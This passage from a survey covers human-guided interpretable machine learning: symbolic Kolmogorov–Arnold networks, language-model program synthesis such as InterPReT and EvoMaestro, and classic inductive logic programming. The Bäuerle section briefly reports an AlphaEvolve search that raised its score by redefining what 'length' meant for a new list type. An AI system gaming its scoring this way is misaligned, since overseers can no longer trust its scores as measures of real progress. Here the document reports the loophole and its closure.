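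To fix this, they test each function inside the network. The program replaces the most important remaining curve with a candidate function, retrains the whole network for 100 steps, records the error and restores the original. After trying all 25 candidates, it keeps the best and moves to the next curve. This takes 2,500 steps per curve, compared with 200 for an ordinary stage of training in the same experiments.

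Sovrano and colleagues compared the methods on ten physics equations while varying the network's width, the penalty and the number of pruning rounds. Testing inside the network gave the lowest median error on seven equations. On one of these, it reduced the error from 9.49 to 0.033 with the same type of curve. On the other three, replacing curves in isolation did best when the network used a different type of curve. They measured prediction error and inspected the formulas informally, so their results don't measure how often the method found the right formula.

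### Functions chosen during training

Other recent methods select the functions during training rather than afterwards. They give every connection a list of candidate functions, each with a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much the function contributes. Training gradually pushes the gates towards 0 or 1.

In *Symbolic-KAN*, Faroughi, Mostajeran and colleagues (2026) constrain the network so that each unit ends up with one function. For data from x², the network kept x in one layer and a square in the next, with a relative error of about 0.001%. For sin(3x)/(1 + x²) + 0.4·cos(5x), the error was 0.8%, and the network kept three sines, a cosine, a square and 1/(1 + x²), spread over three layers. These include the main functions in the true formula, but the network combined them differently.

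Bagrow and Bongard (2026), in *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov–Arnold Networks*, keep a spline among the candidates in case no known function fits. Their method, S2KAN, minimises

½·log(mean squared error) + β·k·log(n)/(2n)

where k is the number of terms in use, n is the number of training rows and β sets the strength of the penalty. With β = 1 and the 659 rows of their concrete data, a new term must reduce the squared error by about 1% to be worth including. A spline counts as 15 terms, so it must achieve about 14%.

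The table shows median results on four real datasets. The last column gives the share of influential curves that a single line, parabola or sine can match with an R² of at least 0.99.

| Data | Method | Curves in use | R² on test data | Curves with a simple match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft wing noise | KAN | 30 | 0.911 | 14% |
| | S2KAN | 26 | 0.912 | 33% |
| Concrete strength | KAN | 448 | 0.915 | 26% |
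| | S2KAN | 61 | 0.894 | 82% |
| Power plant output | KAN | 25 | 0.932 | 13% |
| | S2KAN | 16 | 0.937 | 50% |
| Superconductor temperature | KAN | 30 | 0.696 | 3% |
| | S2KAN | 16 | 0.682 | 25% |

S2KAN was about as accurate as the standard KAN and used fewer and simpler curves. However, the standard KAN was trained without a sparsity penalty and was not pruned, so it skipped the first two of Alice's steps, and the comparison exaggerates the reduction in size. The share of simple curves is only a proxy for interpretability, and it favours S2KAN because its candidate functions included the three used in the test.

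On ten artificial formulas, each with three network designs, S2KAN reached the accuracy target in 23 of 30 cases, and the standard KAN reached it in 29. In one of its failures, S2KAN closed every gate, which left a useless model that by convention scored 100% for simple curves.

### What is left for the person

Someone still has to choose the candidate functions. Bagrow and Bongard left 1/x out of the list for data from sin(x)/x to test what happens when the right function is missing. In three of five runs, the spline learned 1/x almost exactly, so a user could have recognised it from the plot. There was no such clue in the other two runs.

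People also choose the inputs. For the concrete data, Bagrow and Bongard added known quantities such as the ratio of water to cement and the logarithm of the concrete's age. In a model they examined closely, the four most important branches used the logarithm of age but not the raw age. A person had therefore supplied the key transformation for describing how concrete hardens over time, even though the formula appears to have been learned from the data alone.

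The user must also choose the strength of the penalty, and prediction error may be a poor guide. In a simulated food chain of three species, β = 1 reduced the model from 405 parameters to about 88 and still gave small errors one step ahead. But the food chain is chaotic, so tiny differences in the starting populations grow over time, and the typical compressed model had lost this property. An ecologist interested in long-term behaviour would need a weaker penalty, which leaves a larger formula.

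Even correct, familiar curves can be hard to understand together. A KAN that only adds can multiply by using

x·y = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4

Every curve in that network is a straight line or a parabola, but few people would recognise that the network as a whole performs multiplication. *KAN 2.0* therefore introduces nodes that multiply their inputs.

The number of curves is a harder problem. The concrete model still has 61, made from about 75 elementary terms. *KAN 2.0* uses a network with four inputs, three layers of 100 nodes and one output as a speed test, and that network has 20,500 curves. At one minute per curve, a person would need more than 340 hours to inspect them all. *KAN 2.0* acknowledges that a KAN may be interpretable only when it is fairly small, and Faroughi and colleagues add that a deep KAN, written out in full, can be as opaque as an ordinary neural network.

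### Keeping only the neurons a user can interpret

Pan and Zhang (2021), in *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models*, proposed involving the user earlier, before a large network fills up with parts that nobody can interpret. Their method trains an image classifier one layer at a time:

1. The program trains the current layer and all later ones.
2. It shows the user which parts of sample images activate each neuron in the current layer.
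3. The user keeps the neurons that respond to something meaningful, such as a horizontal line, and the program freezes them.
4. The program retrains the other neurons, with a penalty for resembling the frozen ones, and asks again.

The program moves to the next layer when the user has accepted every neuron or finds no more to accept. It can also store accepted patterns and recognise them in a later network, so the user does not have to judge them again.

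On coloured handwritten digits, the five neurons came to represent three colours and two directions of line. On ordinary digits, the first layer learned lines at various angles, and the second added corners and curves. The user had to consider at most 20 neurons in each round, but a modern image classifier would have far more. Each neuron is still a grid of numerical weights, and its meaning exists only in the user's description, so the result is not a symbolic model.

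The networks classified normal digits with 98.4% accuracy, the same as with ordinary training. When Pan and Zhang altered the pixels to mislead the networks, accuracy fell to 39% with user selection, 36% with only a sparsity penalty and 27% with neither. They attribute the advantage to interpretability. But the sparsity-only network also lacked the repeated retraining and the penalty for similar neurons, so the user's choices may not explain the three-point gap between it and the network with user selection. Resistance to altered pixels is also a measure of robustness. Pan and Zhang did not test whether a second person would interpret the neurons in the same way or could use them to predict the network's answers.

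## Turning plain-language instructions into programs

Few people can name the missing term in a formula or recognise a function from its plot, but almost any driver can tell a beginner to slow down before a bend. Language models can turn such instructions into code, so people who have never programmed can guide the learning of a program.

*InterPReT* (Zhu, Oh and Simmons, 2026) uses plain-language instructions in imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying recorded demonstrations. Users teach a car to drive in a racing game by driving it themselves with a gamepad and typing instructions, such as "slow down before turns". A language model converts the instructions into the structure of a short program, and training on the demonstrations sets the program's numerical parameters.

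The same researchers, Zhu, Oh and Simmons, had first tried the idea with expert knowledge in *Sample-Efficient Behavior Cloning Using General Domain Knowledge* (2025). They gave a language model a full description of a strategy for landing a spacecraft in another game. The resulting program had 15 adjustable numbers, and its success rate was at least 20% higher than a similar-sized neural network's when both learned from the same demonstrations. But somebody had to write the whole strategy in one attempt, whereas InterPReT's users can start with a single sentence and add more after watching the car. Their instructions averaged 55 tokens (words or parts of words), about a tenth of what the earlier method needed.

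Leaving the numerical constants to a separate step can improve the programs a language model writes. In *Combining Large Language Models and Gradient-Free Optimization for Automatic Control Policy Synthesis*, Bosio, Guarrera and colleagues (2025) had a small language model write controllers for simulated machines, with and without a numerical routine that tuned the constants. No person guided the search. Tuning improved the results on all five tasks, raising the reward from 533 to 591 for a pendulum and from 34 to 153 for a four-legged robot.

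### From an instruction to a line of code

InterPReT's program receives the car's speed and heading, the position and direction of the next eight pieces of road, and a marker for sharp corners, but not the screen image. It outputs a steering value from −1 (full left) to 1 (full right) and the positions of the two pedals.

Suppose a user writes only "try to stay in the middle of the road". The language model, GPT-5 mini, then works in four steps:

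1. *Variables.* It lists the quantities that the program needs, including some that the user did not mention.
2. *Description.* It explains in English how they depend on one another. Here, the steering combines the car's average distance from the centre of the upcoming road, the road's average direction and the car's current heading.
3. *Connections.* It plans a formula for each variable and guesses whether each influence is positive or negative.
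4. *Code.* It writes the program.

The line for steering is:

```
raw_steer = w_x * mean_tile_x + w_theta * mean_tile_theta + w_head * current_heading
```

The language model sets the three weights to 0.3, −0.4 and −0.2. The first variable is positive when the car is left of the centre, and the second is positive when the road bends left. If a car with a heading of 0 is on a straight road and 0.1 left of the centre, which is halfway to the edge, the program steers by 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, slightly right towards the centre. If the road instead bends left by 0.2, the result is 0.03 − 0.4 × 0.2 = −0.05, and the car turns left.

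Training then adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference between the program's actions and the user's. If the user steered by 0.06 in the first situation, that example would push w_x from 0.3 towards 0.6. Training takes about three minutes.

The user can read the description from step 2 as a summary of the strategy, watch the car drive from any starting position, and add or remove instructions and demonstrations. Adding a demonstration only requires retraining the weights, but after a new instruction the language model writes the whole program again, which takes another three to seven minutes.

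Some users picked up the program's vocabulary from the summary. One summary gave a desired speed of 25 when a sharp corner "(border=1)" was close and 85 when there was none. The user then asked for maximum speed if the road was straight or "the corner is not sharp (border<0.4)". The next program contained this line:

```
target_speed = torch.where(border_max < 0.4, torch.ones_like(base_target), base_target)
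```

If border_max is below 0.4, the target speed is 1, the maximum on the program's scale. Otherwise the previous target applies. Zhu and colleagues see this as a common language that gives users direct control over the program. But the user seems to have read "border" as a scale of sharpness, whereas each piece of road has a border value of 0 or 1. If border_max is the largest of these values, a threshold of 0.1 or 0.9 would have had the same effect.

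### Thirty-four people teach a car to drive

Zhu and colleagues tested InterPReT with 34 people, 29 of whom had little or no experience developing AI. Half used InterPReT, and the other half could give only demonstrations, which trained an ordinary neural network with about 4,900 weights. Everyone taught the car on a single track, retraining it as often as they liked until they were satisfied. A fast car earned them a bonus of up to $5.

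The two groups' cars did about equally well from an ordinary start on that track, with average speeds of 51.5 for InterPReT and 49.6 for the network. The groups were statistically equivalent to within 9 points, a generous margin.

InterPReT's users recorded much less driving, an average of 5,455 data points compared with 9,699. If each data point is a time step, at 25 per second, that is about three and a half minutes of driving compared with six and a half. This difference may overstate how efficiently the program learns, because participants decided when to stop. InterPReT's users may also have recorded less because they could improve the car by typing and had to wait after each new instruction.

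The differences in robustness are better evidence, because the researchers tested every finished car under the same conditions:

| Test | InterPReT's advantage in average speed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ten unseen tracks | 8.1 | 1.8 to 14.4 |
| Training track, difficult starting positions | 8.5 | 0.9 to 16.0 |
| Training track, random noise in the controls | 11.0 | 1.6 to 20.4 |

All three differences are statistically significant, though the intervals are wide. The network matched the demonstrations more closely, with a typical training error of 0.001 against 0.02. It probably copied details of one person's driving on one track, including mistakes, that a short program cannot reproduce. Four people in the network group and none in the InterPReT group played video games at least every other day, but that imbalance would be more likely to help the network.

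Participants rated the two systems almost identically for usability, at about 27.8 points each. Each new version of an InterPReT car was about 1.2 points faster than the last, although the study cannot separate the effect of new instructions from that of new demonstrations.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the instructions or the program structure made the difference by reusing the InterPReT group's data in two ablations, which are tests that remove one part of a system. In one, the language model wrote a program without seeing any instructions. In the other, it used the instructions only to calculate useful inputs for an ordinary neural network. Full InterPReT beat both in every condition. The first result suggests that the instructions added something the language model would not have supplied by itself, and the second suggests that they work better when they shape the whole program.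 However, the participants had chosen their demonstrations while watching InterPReT's mistakes and had stopped when it drove well, so both ablations learned from data that suited full InterPReT.

None of these tests measured understanding, because participants did not have to predict what the car would do next or explain any part of the program. The closest measure was a question about how well they expected the car to drive. InterPReT's users gave higher ratings than the network group for the training track, but not significantly higher ones for new tracks (4.5 against 3.9), even though their cars did drive better there. Zhu and colleagues conclude that users could not identify what made the programs work on new tracks. But each group had 17 people and nobody used both systems, so the study could also have missed a modest difference in expectations.

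### Redirecting a population of programs

InterPReT rewrites a single program. Other systems use genetic programming, with a language model making the changes instead of random mutation. In one of these, Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, the user supplies the scoring function. The language model can generate an explanation for each change, but a run soon produces more code than anyone can read.

*EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface for following and redirecting such a run. Its main view is a tree that grows outwards from the first programs, with each program coloured by its score. A light bulb marks any program that scores at least 15% better than its parent. Clicking on a program shows its scores, a description of the latest change and the code. A chat assistant can explain the code, compare two programs or attach notes to particular lines.

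The expert can intervene in four ways:

- *Suggest:* choose a program and describe in plain language how to change it.
- *Merge:* have the language model combine two programs.
- *Ban:* stop a program from becoming the parent of any more.
- *Pace:* let the search run freely, pause it between generations or advance it one program at a time.

For a merge, EvoMaestro recommends partners mainly by this score:

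r = 0.6 · dissimilarity + 0.4 · quality

Both quantities run from 0 to 1. A partner with a quality of 0.9 and a dissimilarity of 0.3 scores 0.54, while one with a quality of 0.6 and a dissimilarity of 0.8 scores 0.72. By default, dissimilarity is based on the language model's descriptions of its changes and its reasoning about them, so two programs can seem different because the language model described them differently. The expert can choose to compare the code instead.

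A co-author used EvoMaestro for 16 hours over seven days to develop a program that routes traffic in a computing cluster. After 92 automatically generated programs, the best score was about 44,000. The co-author noticed that the leading programs used at most 20 of the 50 seconds allowed and suggested that the best one keep searching until just before the limit. That raised the score to 44,500, and a merge with another program raised it to 45,000. The score reached 45,800 after more than 200 programs. The experiment had no parallel run without a person, so the automatic search might have found the same improvements on its own.

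The user study had 12 participants with experience in algorithm design or optimisation. Each used both EvoMaestro and the web interface of ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system of the same kind, on two different problems with about 50 existing programs each. They first looked for promising programs, described the strategies and searched for programs that exploited flaws in the scoring. They then intervened in EvoMaestro. ShinkaEvolve's interface has no controls for this, so there they wrote down what they would have done.

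| Median rating on a seven-point scale | EvoMaestro | ShinkaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding (higher is better) | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| Usability (higher is better) | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| Overall workload (lower is better) | 3.08 | 4.25 |
| Frustration (lower is better) | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Perceived success at the task (lower is better) | 3.0 | 3.0 |

Participants rated their own understanding as better with EvoMaestro, but they did not feel more successful. The tasks included describing the programs' strategies, but Liang and colleagues do not report how many descriptions were correct. Three participants had taken part in the interviews that shaped EvoMaestro's design. The questions were mostly about the run as a whole and the differences between programs, so a high rating does not mean that a participant could work out a given program's output.

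Liang and colleagues also did not compare the quality of the final programs. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that expert advice improves results. It reports on the use of AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems, one of which was to find small Nikodym sets. A Nikodym set is a set of points in a finite plane of q² points, chosen so that every point of the plane is on a line whose other points all belong to the set.

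Without a hint, AlphaEvolve found sets that left out q·log q points, up to a constant factor. The researchers then told it that sets leaving out about q^(3/2) points were possible, and it eventually found several. For q = 10,201, q^(3/2) is roughly a million and q·log q is roughly 94,000. This was a single comparison, and only someone who knew the literature could have given the hint.

Programs that got better results were not necessarily easier to read. Georgiev and colleagues usually had AlphaEvolve write programs that search for a solution, and they say these programs are not easy to interpret. When they wanted interpretable programs that worked for problems of many sizes, they showed AlphaEvolve only the best solutions for small sizes. They found this encouraged more fundamental ideas, but they did not test how well readers understood the programs.

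### What the language model adds to an instruction

An instruction always leaves some details open, and the language model has to fill them in. The user asked the car to stay in the middle of the road without mentioning compass directions, yet the steering line above apparently depends on them. The only input for the car's heading is an absolute direction, scaled so that a full circle runs from −1 to 1. A car in the middle of a straight road should not steer at all, but with the initial weights it steers by −0.1 if its heading is 0.5 and by +0.1 if its heading is −0.5.

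Training can shrink that weight. But on a single closed track, the car faces each compass direction only on particular stretches, so a weight that does no harm there could misdirect the car on another track. The summary mentions only "the car's current heading", which sounds sensible, so a reader could miss the problem.

Training also cannot add a variable that the language model has left out. InterPReT cannot follow an instruction that goes beyond the demonstrations, such as a request to drive faster than the user did. If a user says "go fast" but drives slowly, it treats the slow speed as fast.

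In *Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming*, Yuan, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied how often such gaps lead to errors, using 394 bugs in programs that DeepSeek V4 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7 had written for 148 difficult tasks. A reader could recognise about four in five of these bugs from a detailed plain-language account of the code. Of those recognisable bugs, 44% to 47%, depending on the model, arose because the request left a choice open and the model chose a plausible option that the user didn't want. For example, the program might filter out records that the user expected to keep, or return a substitute value when it should have reported an error. These were ordinary programming tasks, so the percentages may not apply to programs that also learn from data.

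Users sometimes could not write a complete instruction because they did not yet know what they wanted. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Connors and colleagues (2026) followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments over three months. The mathematicians typically ran a short experiment, saw what went wrong and changed the specification.

The change was often to the scoring function. One mathematician wanted to solve a problem with as few hyperplanes (flat surfaces in a space of many dimensions) as possible, but a score that counted only whole hyperplanes gave no signal of progress towards that goal. The mathematician and a developer discussed adding partial credit for near-solutions. Other changes closed loopholes. In one run, the search had raised its score by creating a new type of list for which "length" meant something different.

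### What a summary can leave out

InterPReT's language model writes the summary before the code and before training, so the summary can describe the program's structure and some constants, but not the trained weights. Nothing prevents training from reversing the sign of a weight, which would make the car do the opposite of what the summary suggests.

Variable names can mislead too. One participant asked the car to move over if it was on the edge of the track, and the program acquired this variable:

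```
edge_proximity = torch.relu(torch.abs(nearest_x) - self.track_half_width)
```

The function relu replaces negative numbers with zero. With a half-width of 0.2, edge_proximity is 0 everywhere on the road, including at the edge, and becomes positive only once the car is on the grass. If none of the demonstrations leaves the road, the variable is zero throughout the training data, and its weight stays at the value the language model guessed. Readers would not see either problem in a summary that mentioned "proximity to the edge".

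*Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code* (Khatib, Pu and colleagues, 2026) tested summaries of finished code. The researchers asked a language model to summarize a program, changed one detail of the program, and asked again in a new session. The model failed if a person could not identify the change by comparing the two summaries. In one case, a function returned the first element of a heap, a data structure that keeps its smallest element first. The changed version returned the last element, but GPT-4 still wrote that the function returned the smallest.

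Khatib and colleagues made 150 alterations to 50 short programs written by people. GPT-4's summaries reflected 49% of the alterations, and the newer GPT-5.2's reflected 85%. Some of the failed summaries were just too general, which may be acceptable in a summary. Others described what such a program normally does instead of what the altered one did. GPT-4 did much worse on longer and more complex programs. In a separate test, its success rate fell from 77% for single functions to 17% for programs with several parts running at once. They did not repeat that test with GPT-5.2, and later models may do better. InterPReT's summaries could be less reliable than these, because the language model writes them before any code exists, or more reliable, because it then writes the code to match. Nobody seems to have measured their reliability.

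An incomplete summary can still help people decide what to read. The mathematicians whom Bäuerle and colleagues studied got only vague overviews from AlphaEvolve's summaries, but used them to pick out programs that deserved a closer look. To judge progress, they relied mostly on the scores, the mathematical objects that the programs produced and plots of those objects, rather than reading programs of more than 1,000 lines. Liang and colleagues warn that EvoMaestro's explanations may be plausible but wrong, and that experts may miss such errors, especially outside their own field.

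Yuan and colleagues propose replacing the free summary with a translation. Fixed rules turn each part of a program into a sentence, so a loop becomes "For each document in document_collection" and a condition begins with "If". The translation keeps the order of the steps and the flow of data. For calls to library functions, such as relu, a language model writes a short phrase, while the rules specify the inputs and where the result goes. A second step compares the translation with the original request and prompts the user about lines that may not match.

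In tests with simulated users, this raised the share of correct programs from 29–73% to 65–94%, depending on the model and the set of tasks. The simulated users had access to the correct solution, so they could answer the questions better than most people. Eight real users, half of them with little programming experience, also tried the method on a few of the tasks, and their results fell within the range of the simulations. The study measured correct programs, time and satisfaction, but not whether users could predict what their programs would do.

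## Correcting rules, logic programs and decision trees as they are learned

A user who watches a car leave the road knows that its program is wrong, but not which line is at fault. Faults are easier to locate in a logic program because it consists of separate if-then rules, called clauses, each of which is true or false on its own. In the early 1980s, Ehud Shapiro built a learner that uses this property to find its own faulty clauses by asking a person simple questions.

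### Tracing a false conclusion to one clause

*An Algorithm That Infers Theories from Facts* (Shapiro, 1981) bases its method on the philosopher Karl Popper's account of science, in which researchers propose bold theories and try to refute them. *The Origins of Inductive Logic Programming* (Sammut) describes the resulting program, the Model Inference System, which starts with an empty theory and reads one example at a time. If the theory implies a false fact, it is too general, and the system finds and removes a false clause. If the theory fails to imply a true fact, it is too specific, and the system adds a clause, preferably a more restricted version of one it removed earlier. The system repeats these repairs until the theory fits every example read so far.

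A family that Muggleton and De Raedt (1994), in *Inductive Logic Programming*, use as an example is small enough to follow by hand. Henry is Jane's father, and Jane is the mother of John and Alice. Suppose the learner knows these facts and has so far proposed two clauses:

1. grandfather(X, Y) ← father(X, Z), parent(Z, Y)
2. parent(X, Y)

Under clause 1, X is Y's grandfather if X is the father of some Z who is a parent of Y. Clause 2 has no conditions, so it makes everybody a parent of everybody. The system starts with clauses this general and restricts them only when they cause errors.

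Henry is Jane's father, and clause 2 implies that Jane is a parent of Henry, so by clause 1 Henry is his own grandfather. The person rejects this conclusion, so the system works backwards through the proof and asks whether Jane is a parent of Henry. The person answers no. That false statement follows from clause 2 alone, so the system removes clause 2.

If the answer had been yes, the system would have gone back another step and asked whether Henry is Jane's father. A second yes would have shown that clause 1 was wrong, because both its conditions would be true and its conclusion false. In either case, the person only has to answer questions about the family, not read any clauses.

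Without clause 2, the theory no longer implies that Henry is John's grandfather. The system therefore tries versions of the removed clause with an extra condition. The version parent(X, Y) ← father(X, Y) is true but does not help, because Jane is John's mother. The version parent(X, Y) ← mother(X, Y) accounts for both grandchildren. If the person later mentions that Henry also has a son, Tom, who has a daughter, the theory again fails to imply a true fact, and the system adds the version with "father".

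Shapiro proved that, with a general enough way of restricting clauses, the system eventually reaches a correct theory and keeps it. This may take very long, and no one can tell from the examples alone when it has happened. Sammut considers the inefficient search the main practical weakness. With two relations and three variables, the system could add 2 × 3² = 18 conditions to a clause, and there are 18² = 324 ways to add two in order. With ten relations, these numbers rise to 90 and 8,100. A rule template would reduce the number of options by fixing which variables the conditions share.

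### Judging objects instead of formulas

CONFUCIUS, which Brian Cohen developed in 1978, showed its trainer a proposed description in logic and asked whether it belonged to the concept. Only a trainer who already knew the logical definition could answer correctly. Sammut's 1981 program, Marvin, instead used the description to construct an object and asked about that. Given a red ball, for instance, it might drop the colour from its description, construct a blue ball and ask whether this was also an example of the concept.

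Most people find it easier to judge an example object, such as a ball, than a formula, but approving any number of examples does not prove that a description is right. Sammut dealt with this by assuming that Marvin's memory already contained every property and relation it needed. Under that assumption, a single well-chosen object is enough to distinguish a correct generalisation from one that is too broad. The trainer no longer had to judge formulas, but Marvin could not work unless somebody had first given it a complete vocabulary.

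In all three programs, the person mainly said what was true rather than what was readable. Ryszard Michalski was among the first to consider how people would use the learned rules. In the 1970s he designed a description language to be readable, and he recommended using few alternatives, few conditions per rule and as little recursion (rules that refer to themselves) as possible.

Later programs learned without asking questions. FOIL, from 1990, learns clauses from a fixed set of examples. Richards and Mooney (1995) note that existing systems for repairing incorrect clauses generally needed a user to isolate the fault, and they present FORTE, which does not need one. A learner can find accurate clauses alone if it has enough good examples, but not if the examples are misleading, for instance because all the positive ones happen to share an irrelevant property. Somebody then has to examine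 the reasons behind the learner's answers.

### Rejecting one condition of a rule

In *Mutual Explanations for Cooperative Decision Making in Medicine*, Schmid and Finzel (2020) extended Aleph, an inductive logic programming system, as part of a project on medical images. An expert can ask for a verbal explanation of a classification and correct the classification, the explanation or both. The system turns a correction of the explanation into a constraint on its next search.

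In an invented example, the system has learned this rule for recognising an advanced tumour in a tissue sample S:

advanced(S) ← contains(S, A), tumour(A), contains(S, B), fat(B), larger(A, B)

The explanation is that the sample contains tumour tissue and fat, and that the tumour area is larger. A pathologist rejects only the last condition, because the relative size of the areas depends on where the sample was cut. The system must now search for a rule without "larger". If it just deletes the condition, the rule also covers early tumours in samples that happen to contain fat, so it has to find a replacement, such as touches(A, B).

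Both rules might fit the existing samples perfectly, in which case the pathologist's objection adds information that is not in the data. In Shapiro's system, by contrast, a true conclusion never leads to a question about the clause behind it, so a rule that gives right answers for a bad reason can remain until a counterexample turns up.

A rejection usually leaves most of the candidate rules to search. If there are 30 possible conditions and a rule uses four of them, there are 27,405 combinations. Banning one condition leaves 23,751, while requiring one leaves only 3,654, so an expert helps far more by naming a condition that belongs in the rule than by naming one that does not. Like a wrong template, a mistaken constraint of either kind can exclude the correct rule.

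### Drawing the splits of a decision tree

People can also guide the learning of a decision tree by choosing each branching question from a picture of the data. In *Interactive machine learning* (Ware, Frank and colleagues, 2001), users built whole trees this way. Ware (2013) describes the version in the machine-learning software Weka. The user picks two attributes, sees the data as a scatter plot and draws a polygon around a group of points. Points inside the polygon go down one branch and points outside go down the other. The user then splits each branch in the same way or hands it over to a learning algorithm.

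A polygon can replace many ordinary splits. Suppose x and y are whole numbers from 1 to 10, and a case is positive whenever y is greater than x. A tree that compares one variable at a time with a threshold needs at least 18 splits to classify all 100 combinations correctly, whereas a user can separate the positive cases with one diagonal line.

Ware and colleagues found that users could often build good classifiers without help from a learning algorithm, even if they knew nothing about the subject. The users' decision trees could compete with those of the best algorithms of the time when a few attributes were enough for good predictions. The algorithms did better when the classes depended on interactions among many attributes.

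The interface plots two attributes at a time, which makes this result easy to understand. With 20 attributes there are 190 possible scatter plots at every branch, and the useful pattern may not appear in any of them. If a case is positive when an odd number of three yes-or-no attributes are "yes", a plot of any two attributes shows an even mixture of positive and negative cases everywhere. Many tree-learning algorithms also have trouble choosing the first split for such data, but they can go on to make hundreds more, which would tire a person.

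Ware and colleagues also constructed an artificial problem in which a user with domain knowledge produced a much more accurate tree than the automatic learners. This shows that such problems can exist, but not how common they are. They also say that small trees defined by experts will generally be more intelligible than automatic ones. Fewer branches make a tree easier to follow, but an irregular polygon is harder to put into words than a threshold. A reader can see on the plot whether a point lies inside the polygon, but without the plot would have to work from a list of its corners. Users of Milani and colleagues' PASTEL have less to do, because they only compare finished trees.

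### Penalising a network for using the wrong property

An image has no ready-made attributes for a decision tree or a logic program to use. Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2021), in *Right for the Right Concept*, trained a neural network to supply them. The first part of their model turns an image into a table that lists each object's shape, size, material, colour and position. The second part uses the table to classify the image.

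Only the table is symbolic. A second neural network reasons from it, so a person cannot calculate the answer by hand. To explain an answer, a program estimates how much each table entry contributed. It gradually raises the entries from zero to their actual values and adds up how strongly the output responds to each. This method explains a black box after the fact, so it is open to Rudin's objection that the explanation may be wrong. Stammer and colleagues mention rule-based classifiers as a possible replacement for the second network.

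Corrections enter through the training loss:

loss = classification error + λ · (visual mismatch) + (1 − λ) · (symbolic mismatch)

The visual mismatch compares the image regions the model relied on with the regions a user marked. The symbolic mismatch compares the importance of the table entries with the user's rule. The weight λ balances the two.

Suppose the user's rule makes "large" and "cube" relevant, each with a target importance of 1, and "grey" irrelevant, with a target of 0. If the model's importance scores are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, the mean squared mismatch is (0.49 + 0.36 + 0.81)/3 = 0.55. If training changes the scores to 0.8, 0.9 and 0.1, the mismatch falls to 0.02. These numbers are invented, but Stammer and colleagues used this kind of mismatch in their main experiment.

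They tested the method on computer-generated scenes whose training images contain deliberately misleading patterns. The first data set has three classes. Every image in the first class contains a large cube and a large cylinder, and the large cube is always grey in the training images. Every image in the second class contains a small metal cube and a small sphere, and the sphere is always metal in the training images. Neither pattern holds in the test images. The third class has no misleading pattern. A second data set has seven classes, four of them with misleading patterns. Each class has 3,000 training images and 750 test images.

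| Model | Three classes, images with the trap | Three classes, test images | Seven classes, test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image network | 99.6% | 70.3% | 84.5% |
| The same, with visual corrections | 99.7% | 70.8% | 89.3% |
| Two-part model | 98.6% | 81.7% | 91.0% |
| Two-part model, with symbolic corrections | 100.0% | 91.3% | 95.0% |

The visual corrections barely helped with three classes because the grey colour and the cube occupy the same pixels. After the corrections, the ordinary network concentrated on the right objects, but a user who marks the cube as relevant cannot mark its colour as irrelevant, which the table allows. The symbolic corrections also brought the importance scores closer to the true rules, reducing the scores' error by 73% on the three-class data.

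In this experiment, a simulated user supplied the complete and correct rule for every class. A person who knew those rules could write the second part of the model as a short logic program instead of training it.

In a second experiment, closer to what a real user might do, the simulated user noticed only that grey was irrelevant and gave one general instruction, never to use it. Accuracy rose from 53.0% to 83.6% on the first class, but only from 81.7% to 83.3% over all three. The classes are equally large, so average accuracy on the other two must have fallen. If the first-class figure is the share of its images that the model classified correctly, that average fell from about 96% to 83%. The published figures have margins of 3 to 10 percentage points, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Even so, a correct instruction about one class seems to have reduced accuracy on the others, and a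 user who checked only the first class would not have noticed.

### What a wrong or inconsistent answer does

Shapiro's method is sensitive to users' mistakes. Suppose the person misreads the question about Jane and Henry and answers that Jane is a parent of Henry. The system then asks whether Henry is Jane's father, receives a correct yes, and removes clause 1, which was right. It cannot detect the mistake, because the answers contradict each other only for someone who already knows what a grandfather is. Such errors are more likely with longer proofs. If finding the one faulty clause takes eight answers and each is right 95% of the time, the system identifies the faulty clause in only 0.95⁸ = 66% of cases.

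A penalty in the loss is more forgiving, because a single correction shifts the model only slightly, but it turns disagreement into a compromise. If half the corrections mark a material as relevant, with a target of 1, and the other half mark it as irrelevant, with a target of 0, the mismatch is smallest when its importance is 0.5, which matches neither set of corrections. A logic learner given both constraints would find no acceptable rule, which is inconvenient but exposes the disagreement.

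When the learner chooses the cases, people can also answer correctly and still form the wrong impression of the model. *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning* (Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso, 2020) demonstrated this with 941 blue points and 25 small clusters containing 100 red points in total. After about ten examples, the classifier recognised a few red clusters and labelled everything else blue with high confidence. It selected only cases where its predictions were uncertain, and these lay around the clusters it had already found. A user who saw its predictions and explanations improve there could easily conclude that it worked everywhere.

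Their remedy is to show a summary of the whole classifier and let the user choose the next example. They divided the points into ten groups and showed a typical point and the predicted colour for each. In the simulation, this revealed red clusters that the classifier had missed. It is also more work for the user, who has to understand the summary and find the errors. The simulated user looked up the group with the most wrong predictions, which a real user could not do without knowing the right answers.

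A short rule list or decision tree is an exact summary of the whole model, so a reader can question a branch that none of the learner's examples has reached.

### When the person and the model mean different things

Even a careful, consistent person may use a word in a different sense from the learner's data. If Tom adopted his daughter, someone thinking of legal parents will say he is her parent, but a database of births may not list him as her father. Shapiro's system would then search for a clause to explain the exception, although the only problem is that "parent" has two meanings.

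With images, the risk is greater because a network has to learn what each word refers to. Stammer and colleagues trained the first part of their model on scenes with correct labels for every object, so it learned a meaning of "grey" close to a person's, but it still made some mistakes. When they replaced its table of predicted attributes with the true ones, the corrected model's test accuracy rose from 91% to nearly 100%. Most of the remaining errors therefore came from the table, and correcting the model's reasoning could not fix them.

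Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2021), in *Neural-Symbolic Integration for Interactive Learning and Conceptual Grounding*, let users define concepts with examples. To define "striped", a user supplies images with and without stripes, and a simple classifier learns to distinguish them using the activity inside a larger image network. The user can then measure how closely the network's behaviour agrees with a logical rule, on a scale from 0 to 1. The rule "every striped animal of the horse family is a zebra" scored 0.98 over 3,000 images.

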